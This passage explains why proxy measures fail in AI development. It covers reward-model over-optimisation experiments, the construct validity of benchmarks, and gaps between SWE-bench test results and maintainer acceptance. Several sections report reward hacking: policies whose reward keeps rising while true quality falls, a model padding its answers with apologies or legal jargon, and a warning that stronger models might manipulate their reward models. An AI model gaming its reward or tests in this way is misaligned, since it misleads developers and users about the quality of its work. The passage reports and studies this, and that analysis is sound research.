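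On the model's ordinary answers, reward and acceptability correlate at 0.82, a much stronger correlation than any found for teaching style or journals. If the developer then trains the model with the penalty described above, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Penalty λ | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average acceptability |
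|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimisation against a reward model mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but strong optimisation replaces good answers with bad ones while the average reward keeps rising. The reward correlated highly with human preference when bad answers were rare, but training made them more common.

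*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy trained on those scores produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the rise and fall precisely with people would have been very expensive, because it takes many comparisons at every stage of optimisation. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a "gold" reward model to stand in for human preference. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and checked the results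 with the gold one.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for each method of optimisation:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the original policy scores 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimised one, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficients α and β are positive and are fitted to the data separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. The second formula cannot be right for very small *d*, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

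For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues settled on their own formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the results well.

Under these formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. A developer who optimizes that far has used the computing power to produce a policy no better than the original, even though its reward score is higher than ever.

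As reward models grew larger, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

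In these experiments, the penalty gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than training without it and stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to extremal error, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They did not expect adversarial effects, since their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but they warned that the formulas might break down for stronger models. Their policies came from the GPT-3 series, now several generations old, so the warning applies to today's stronger models.

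This experiment differs from the corruption Scriven described because nobody faked anything. An evaluator can sometimes protect an indicator from people by keeping it secret, but that isn't possible in training, because the program that adjusts the policy needs the scores.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty can protect a policy from a reward model's errors. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Whether the penalty can protect the policy depends on how often enormous errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as *t* grows.

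Suppose the original policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/*t*² of exceeding *t*. A new policy could get a reward above 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by more than 1, but its KL divergence from the original policy would be only about 0.006 nats. If it instead got a reward above a million once in a million answers, the average would rise just as much, but the KL divergence would be about 0.00001 nats. The penalty would then be negligible, and almost every answer would be the same as before. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, exceeding 1,000 once in 1,000 answers would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats.

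Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. When the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless or harmful depends on the tails.

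To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of text sequences looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. The best text they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

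This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but it does not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. If their reward models were also light-tailed, the decline probably occurred because the errors were not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

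### Evidence since the gold-model experiment

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust the policy directly from people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the general shape seems better established than the exact formula.

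The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a *rubric*, a list of points on which a judge marks each answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell by about three points, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. A rubric resembles one of Scriven's checklists, but listing criteria does not prevent the problem if training can exploit how the judge marks them.

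Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They studied how the amount of comparison data limits useful optimisation, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. This formula fit the results with an R² between 97% and 99%.

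The formula implies that a developer should let K grow only as fast as log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Returns also diminish steeply. Taken literally, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion (1,000⁴) comparisons.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline in true reward. If a reward model adds the same constant to every score, all its scores are wrong but it still ranks every answer correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. The paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, as well as follow the familiar rise and then fall.

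*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training lowered a legal model's accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4, while its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes settings in which reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true performance declined. A KL limit that is safe for one reward model may therefore be far too loose for another.

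A single gold score can also fail to show over-optimisation. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies against a visual reward model and found that overall task success can rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. Someone who plotted only the success rate would conclude that optimisation had not yet gone too far.

Developers can reduce over-optimisation but have not eliminated it. Larger reward models and more data help, and so does combining several reward models, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. If the coefficients stay the same in every round, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that splitting the same distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log *k* to the final gold score. Going from one round to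 two would then raise the score as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains diminish.

### The gold model as a proxy for people

Gao and colleagues define the gold score as the true criterion in their gold-model experiment. Outside the experiment, the score only predicts what labellers would choose, which they name as the main limitation of their work. They measured how far a small model departs from a large one, but optimisation can also exploit the difference between the large model and people.

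Dubois and colleagues found that the choice of stand-in can change conclusions about over-optimisation. They trained and tested models with three sources of preferences: crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a mixture of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. With crowdworkers, the models' success rate against a reference model rose and then fell, which confirms that over-optimisation also occurs with human preferences. The noisy mixture reproduced this pattern. The single GPT-4 prompt did not, although it agreed with the majority of crowdworkers about as often as another person would. A researcher using it as the gold standard would have wrongly concluded that developers could safely optimise for much longer.

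Dubois and colleagues suspect that people's inconsistency is part of the reason. Noisy labels produce a worse reward model, and GPT-4's labels varied much less than people's. Agreement with people on individual comparisons was therefore a poor guide to whether the stand-in would reveal over-optimisation.

Labellers' choices are also only a proxy for quality. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* tended to prefer longer answers, and keeping the best of 16 answers doubled the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Stiennon and colleagues found that their model's advantage over human-written summaries shrank by about five percentage points after they adjusted for length. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but preferences alone cannot show how much.

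A developer who knows only that the reward score rose during training cannot tell whether the policy is still improving or is already past its peak. Having people make new comparisons can usually settle this, and it costs far less than using people throughout training. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have people compare one model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. If people prefer the new answers, the policy has improved by their standards. To find out whether the answers are also more accurate, somebody has to check the facts.

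## AI benchmarks read as measures of general abilities

Developers test whether a model's answers are correct by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks compare each answer with a known correct one, so they largely avoid the problem of labellers who prefer longer answers. However, if a model answers 95% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly, its developers are likely to present the score in a press release as evidence of "mathematical reasoning", or simply of "reasoning", although it only measures performance on those questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities.

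When a benchmark is read as a measure of general ability, the true criterion is that ability, which nobody can test completely. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that people use a general-purpose model for far more tasks than a fixed benchmark can represent. People also disagree about what the abilities are. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) mentions a collection of about 70 definitions of intelligence and doubts that more effort would produce one that everybody accepts. A benchmark avoids both problems because a computer can mark a thousand answers cheaply, and nobody has to agree on a definition of reasoning first.

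### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as openness to experience, which they cannot measure directly, as they can height. They call such a trait a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Branford and Kraft explain in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the question of construct validity arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a construct.

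Several kinds of evidence bear on it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists content validity, which is whether a test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to test, and criterion validity, which is whether scores correlate with some outcome outside the test. ("Criterion" here means that outside outcome, not a criterion of merit in Scriven's sense.) Two other kinds concern how tests correlate with one another:

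- *Convergent validity*: tests of the same ability should agree, so a model that does well on one should do well on the others.
- *Discriminant validity*: tests of different abilities should agree less than tests of the same one.

Kearns illustrates both with mathematics. If the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores correlated as well with scores on a geography quiz as with FrontierMath scores, we would have no reason to think that either benchmark measured mathematics in particular, because both might measure a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

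### What the designers of benchmarks report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often designers offer evidence of this kind. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, nearly all published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the experts recorded the ability the designers wanted to measure, their tasks and scoring rule, and their claims about the results.

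About 78% of the articles defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 39% took at least some questions from data that was easy to get, which can distort the result. For example, exams that students sit without a calculator use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% presented some evidence of construct validity.

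The reviewers counted generously for the last figure, including cases where the designers only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Some of the other judgements were difficult, and when two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some influential ones.

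Reviews like this one establish what designers reported. A benchmark might be valid even if its designers said nothing about validity, and a long justification might be wrong. Researchers have to look at the scores to find out whether a benchmark is valid.

### Whether tests of reasoning and knowledge differ

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, ranked the models on each benchmark, and calculated how strongly the rankings correlated. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers, which left 48.

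The capability benchmarks passed the convergent test, since those with the same label ranked the models in similar ways. They mostly failed the discriminant test. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other. Only the summarisation rankings were distinct from those for other capabilities. Many of the safety benchmarks failed even the convergent test, though Desai and colleagues caution that a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

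They then repeated the comparison with individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions each model would answer correctly, first using a single ability level for both benchmarks and then a separate level for each. They measured accuracy as the probability that a prediction ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Separate levels raised this probability by an average of 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for pairs of a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were different abilities, the second gain should have been larger. The method can detect different abilities, since the gain was 0.062 for pairs that combined a test of refusing harmful requests with a test of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

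Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). A model's rank on a "reasoning" test may therefore depend considerably on how it handles multiple-choice questions, or on which answers the grading model tends to favor.

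Some benchmarks may be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias result for a new model.

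### The common factor

These results do not quite show that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. Vocabulary and running speed correlate strongly among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age, and the correlation would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. The 53 models also varied widely, with the open ones ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, so their reasoning and knowledge scores may correlate partly because both increase with model size.

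Two distinct abilities can fail the discriminant test if the models differ enough in general quality. Suppose a model's reasoning is *s* + *u* and its knowledge is *s* + *v*, where the shared part *s* comes from the model's size and general training and has a variance of 4 across models. The parts *u* and *v* are independent of *s* and of each other, and each has a variance of 1. Reasoning and knowledge then correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, but among models with the same *s* they do not correlate at all. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for such a common influence.

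Researchers usually look for a general ability with factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved quantities, or *factors*. In three 2026 papers, one factor accounts for most of the variance in benchmark scores, although many leaderboards treat each benchmark as a measure of a separate, unrelated ability, an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) calls naive. The factor's share is 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, almost 70% for another collection in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, and 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Even in the last of these, scores on the coding test HumanEval hardly correlated (0.04) with those on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that was not among the five. The size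 of the common factor therefore depends partly on which tests are included.

### A model that separates size from ability

Kearns suspected that the common factor was largely a stand-in for the size of the models, and built a statistical model to separate the two. It has three parts:

1. Each score is a weighted sum of a few abilities plus an error. For AI model *j* on test *i*, with abilities numbered *k*, this is B_ij = Σ_k L_ik F_kj + E_ij. The weight L_ik, called a loading, indicates how much test *i* draws on ability *k*. If mathematics benchmarks are valid, they should have large loadings on one ability and other tests should have small ones.
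2. Scores need a correction for guessing and for the ceiling at 100%. If *c* is the score that guessing would earn, Kearns replaces a score B with log[(B − *c*)/(1 − B)], apart from constants that set the scale. On questions with two options, where *c* is 0.5, a rise from 75% to 85% then counts as 0.85 and a rise from 85% to 95% as 1.35.
3. Each ability depends partly on size: F_kj = w_k log n_j + ε_kj. Here n_j is the number of parameters in model *j*, w_k is how much ability *k* grows with size, and ε_kj is whatever size does not explain. Size can then raise every ability without counting as an ability itself.

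Kearns fitted this model to the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 types of task from BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the scores predicted from size alone. Ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was associated mainly with simple counting and parsing, the second with reasoning steps and common sense, and the third with tracking a long sequence of changes.

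The thesis's own comparisons do not support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. A version with the correction for guessing but without the size term split the variance in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the split must be due mostly to the correction. Size also accounted for only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. Kearns's model predicted scores on held-out tasks with a smaller average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64).

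Larger models may also really be better at most things. If so, a factor that tracks size reflects a real difference in ability, like a ten-year-old's advantage over a five-year-old. The thesis does establish that the apparent number of abilities changes with how the statistician treats the scores, which is a good reason not to assume that a leaderboard column measures the ability named in its heading.

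### Two tests of validity that disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, measure anything other benchmarks do not. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, which had enough scores for 421 model configurations (one model can appear at several effort levels). Only 96 of these had results on all twelve benchmarks, four of which were economic. Developers of leading models rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead.

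The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own after this adjustment. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it explained more variance than a factor in random data usually would. The second factor explained about 0.91 benchmarks' worth of variance, less than the 1.57 required, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance. Three factors accounted for 81%, a small but statistically reliable improvement, so one number was not enough on this test. The average did better than the three factors with prediction methods based on decision trees, but these methods were less accurate overall.

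Zhu explains that a new factor has to be large to pass the first test, while an improvement in prediction only has to be reliably above zero to pass the second. The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Three factors improved predictions slightly more for the eight ordinary benchmarks than for the economic ones, and the eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks. The predictive test therefore suggests that models differ in more than one way, but it does not establish that economic benchmarks measure something distinct. Zhu accepts that establishing this would require hiding all four economic benchmarks at once or comparing them with an outside measure of work. Without an outside measure, neither test can determine whether a model with a high economic score is good at paid work.

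### One score and five claims

Whether a score is direct evidence or a proxy depends on the claim it is used to support. GSM8K is a benchmark of school math word problems. Suppose a model answers 950 out of 1,000 such problems correctly. The table starts with the narrowest claim someone might make about the model, and the claim in each later row relies on the premises in the rows above it as well as its own.

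| Claim | Premise added |
|---|---|
| It solves about 95% of problems of this type | The questions are a fair sample, the answer key is right, and the model did not see the questions in training |
| It solves school word problems as people really pose them | Rewording, new names and awkward numbers make little difference |
| It is good at mathematical reasoning | Word problems are representative of the rest of mathematics, such as geometry and proof |
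| It reasons well | Models that reason well about mathematics also reason well about other subjects |
| It will reason well in a particular job | The job presents problems in a similar way and allows a similar rate of error |

The score is *constitutive* of the first claim, because the claim means that the model can solve problems of this type. The evaluator has a sample of the criterion itself, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The premises can still be false. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions were in the training data.

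The same 950 correct answers are only *indicative* of whether the model reasons well. A model could be good at sums and bad at interpreting contracts, so its results on sums are relevant to contracts only if the two abilities tend to go together in similar models. Mathematical reasoning is an intermediate case, because solving word problems is a part of it, but only a small part.

Each uncertain premise also makes the whole argument less likely to hold. If the first premise were certain and each of the other four had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the argument would have about a 66% chance of holding (0.9⁴). Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

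Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning well simply consists in getting reasoning problems right. Nguyen contrasts behaviourists, who attribute understanding on the basis of what a system can do, with people who think it requires the right internal processes or some connection to perception and action. If the behaviourists are right about reasoning too, doing well on a sufficiently broad benchmark would constitute reasoning well, and the fault of existing benchmarks is that they are too narrow. If the others are right, a score can only ever be an indicator. Most users can ignore the dispute, because someone who wants a tax return done needs it to be correct, whether or not the model reasoned.

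Designers can avoid much of the problem by claiming less. Branford and Kraft quote the creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, who say that high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions". That claim is close to the one in the first row of the table, though the exam's name suggests a broader one. Critics have objected most strongly to benchmarks presented as measures of general ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes an earlier paper that called this framing "dangerous and deceptive".

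### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The common factor also provides the best defence of reading scores broadly. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a score carries information well beyond its own questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

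score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

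The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models link them. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the fit was still good. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The capability estimates also predicted how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. This task length came from a separate study, and the R² was 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison.

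A scale like this can be used to rank models that are far apart, and it is particularly useful for tracking trends, because models soon score too high on any single benchmark for it to show further progress. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year up to late 2025, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The rate seems to have almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This finding is somewhat uncertain, because the same method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, but the separate study of task lengths found a similar change.

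The scale still depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only part of economically useful work. "Capability" on this scale therefore means performance on tests like these.

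A model's score on a general ability scale is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular job. Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes leading systems that could answer expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A warehouse that wanted to count its stock from photographs would have learned little from those systems' general scores.

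The problem is worse for a buyer choosing among the best current models, because their general scores are so close together. In Zhu's data, the plain average explained 77% of the variance in economic scores. Suppose the buyer shortlists models whose averages spread only a quarter as widely as those of the whole group. The variance that the average explains falls from 0.77 to 0.77/4², or about 0.05. If the unexplained variance stays at 0.23, the average explains only 0.05/0.28, or about 17%, of the variance in economic scores among the shortlisted models. A general score is a sensible way to draw up the shortlist, but to choose from it the buyer has to try the models on samples of the actual work.

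## Coding agents judged by automated tests

Open-source projects provide many samples of real software work, because they publish their bug reports, the code changes that fixed the bugs and the tests developers wrote to check the fixes. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns these records into 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. It tests *coding agents*, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. Fixing a real bug is much closer to a programmer's job than answering exam questions, so a SWE-bench score can seem to measure how useful an agent would be at work.

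### How SWE-bench Verified works

Each task comes from an *issue*, which is a bug report or feature request that a project has already dealt with. An evaluation has four steps:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
2. The agent edits the code.
3. The evaluator runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The others passed before the original fix and should still pass, which shows that the agent has not broken anything else.
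4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*) screen 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard by September 2025, 74 of them from companies. The best entry had solved 76.8% of the tasks.

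### A chain of proxies

A manager who expects an agent with a high score to save the company time is relying on a chain in which each item is a proxy for the next:

tests passed → change correct → change accepted by the maintainers → developers' time saved

A change can pass the tests and still be wrong, because the tests check only some of what the code should do. The maintainers responsible for a project's code may reject a correct change because it is badly written or because they do not want the feature. Developers may also spend longer getting an acceptable change from an agent than writing the change themselves.

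A chain of good proxies can be a poor proxy overall. Suppose that the correlation at each of the three links is 0.8, and that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The correlation between tests passed and time saved is then 0.8³, or about 0.51. Without the second assumption, the correlations at the links only limit the overall correlation to a range, which can be wide. With two links of 0.7 each, it could be anywhere from just below zero to 1.

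### Whether a change that passes the tests is correct

Researchers usually look for wrong changes by writing more tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool that generates tests on which an agent's change and the original human fix behave differently. It found that some changes that had passed were wrong, and that the benchmark inflated scores by leaving out test files that the original fix had not modified.

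In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for parts of the code that the existing tests never ran, then had a program write plausible but wrong fixes and further tests to catch them. They applied the new tests to the 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard in early 2026. About one in five of the changes that had passed now failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

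Tests can also be too strict. One issue report for Django, a web framework, describes a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the code to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which the report doesn't mention. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for such tests. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

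Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, then regraded 2,186 changes that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more changes through, and when they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed changes passed. The difference is strong evidence that many of the flagged tests were unfair, although some of the 61% are probably wrong in ways that the looser tests miss. Counting all of the 61% as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks out of 500 to each entry, with a median of 45.

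We can combine the two kinds of error for an agent that passes the tests on 79 of 100 tasks, using Yu and colleagues' result for the top agent and Aggarwal and Hu's median, which is an upper limit.

| | Change is correct | Change is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 62 | 17 |
| Tests failed | 9 | 12 |

About 71 of the changes are correct, so the score of 79 is only eight points too high. But the tests give the wrong result for 26 of the 100 changes. Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel in the total, so the score is a better guide to an agent's overall success rate than a pass is to whether a particular change is correct.

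### Whether maintainers would accept it

In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models. The models, which date from mid-2024 to September 2025, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

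Some reviewers reject changes that others would accept. To measure how much this mattered, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged into their official code. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

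The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change, which METR does not test. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37% of the test-passing changes, so under this assumption the share of good changes is 0.37/0.68, or about 54%. If maintainers accept 10% of bad changes by mistake, the share is (0.37 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 47%. The 68% is also uncertain, because it is based on only 47 changes and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The data therefore support an estimate of "roughly half" but not a more exact figure.

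Some of the rejected changes were incorrect because they did not fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

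METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The study therefore shows how much a test score overstates the number of changes ready to merge as first submitted, but it does not set a limit on what the models could achieve with feedback. There is weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the automated score, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

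METR also had maintainers review a few changes that had failed the tests, and found a valid one in only 1 of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu, who suggest that more than a third of failures could be correct. Both results could be roughly right, since METR's sample is small and the standards differ (a maintainer can reject a change that works).

Outside the benchmark, agents submit their work to projects as *pull requests*, which are proposed changes for maintainers to review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises several comparisons with human work, including one in which projects merged pull requests written with Claude Code less often than other pull requests by the same developers. Many of the reasons for rejection are unrelated to the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests by hand and attributed only 34 of them,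 about 6%, to an incorrect or incomplete implementation. Maintainers rejected 24 because they did not want the feature, and many others duplicated existing work. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) found that the most common obstacles for agents' bug fixes were failed tests and issues that another pull request had already resolved. SWE-bench gives an agent one open issue that the project is known to have wanted fixed, so it cannot test whether the agent would choose useful work.

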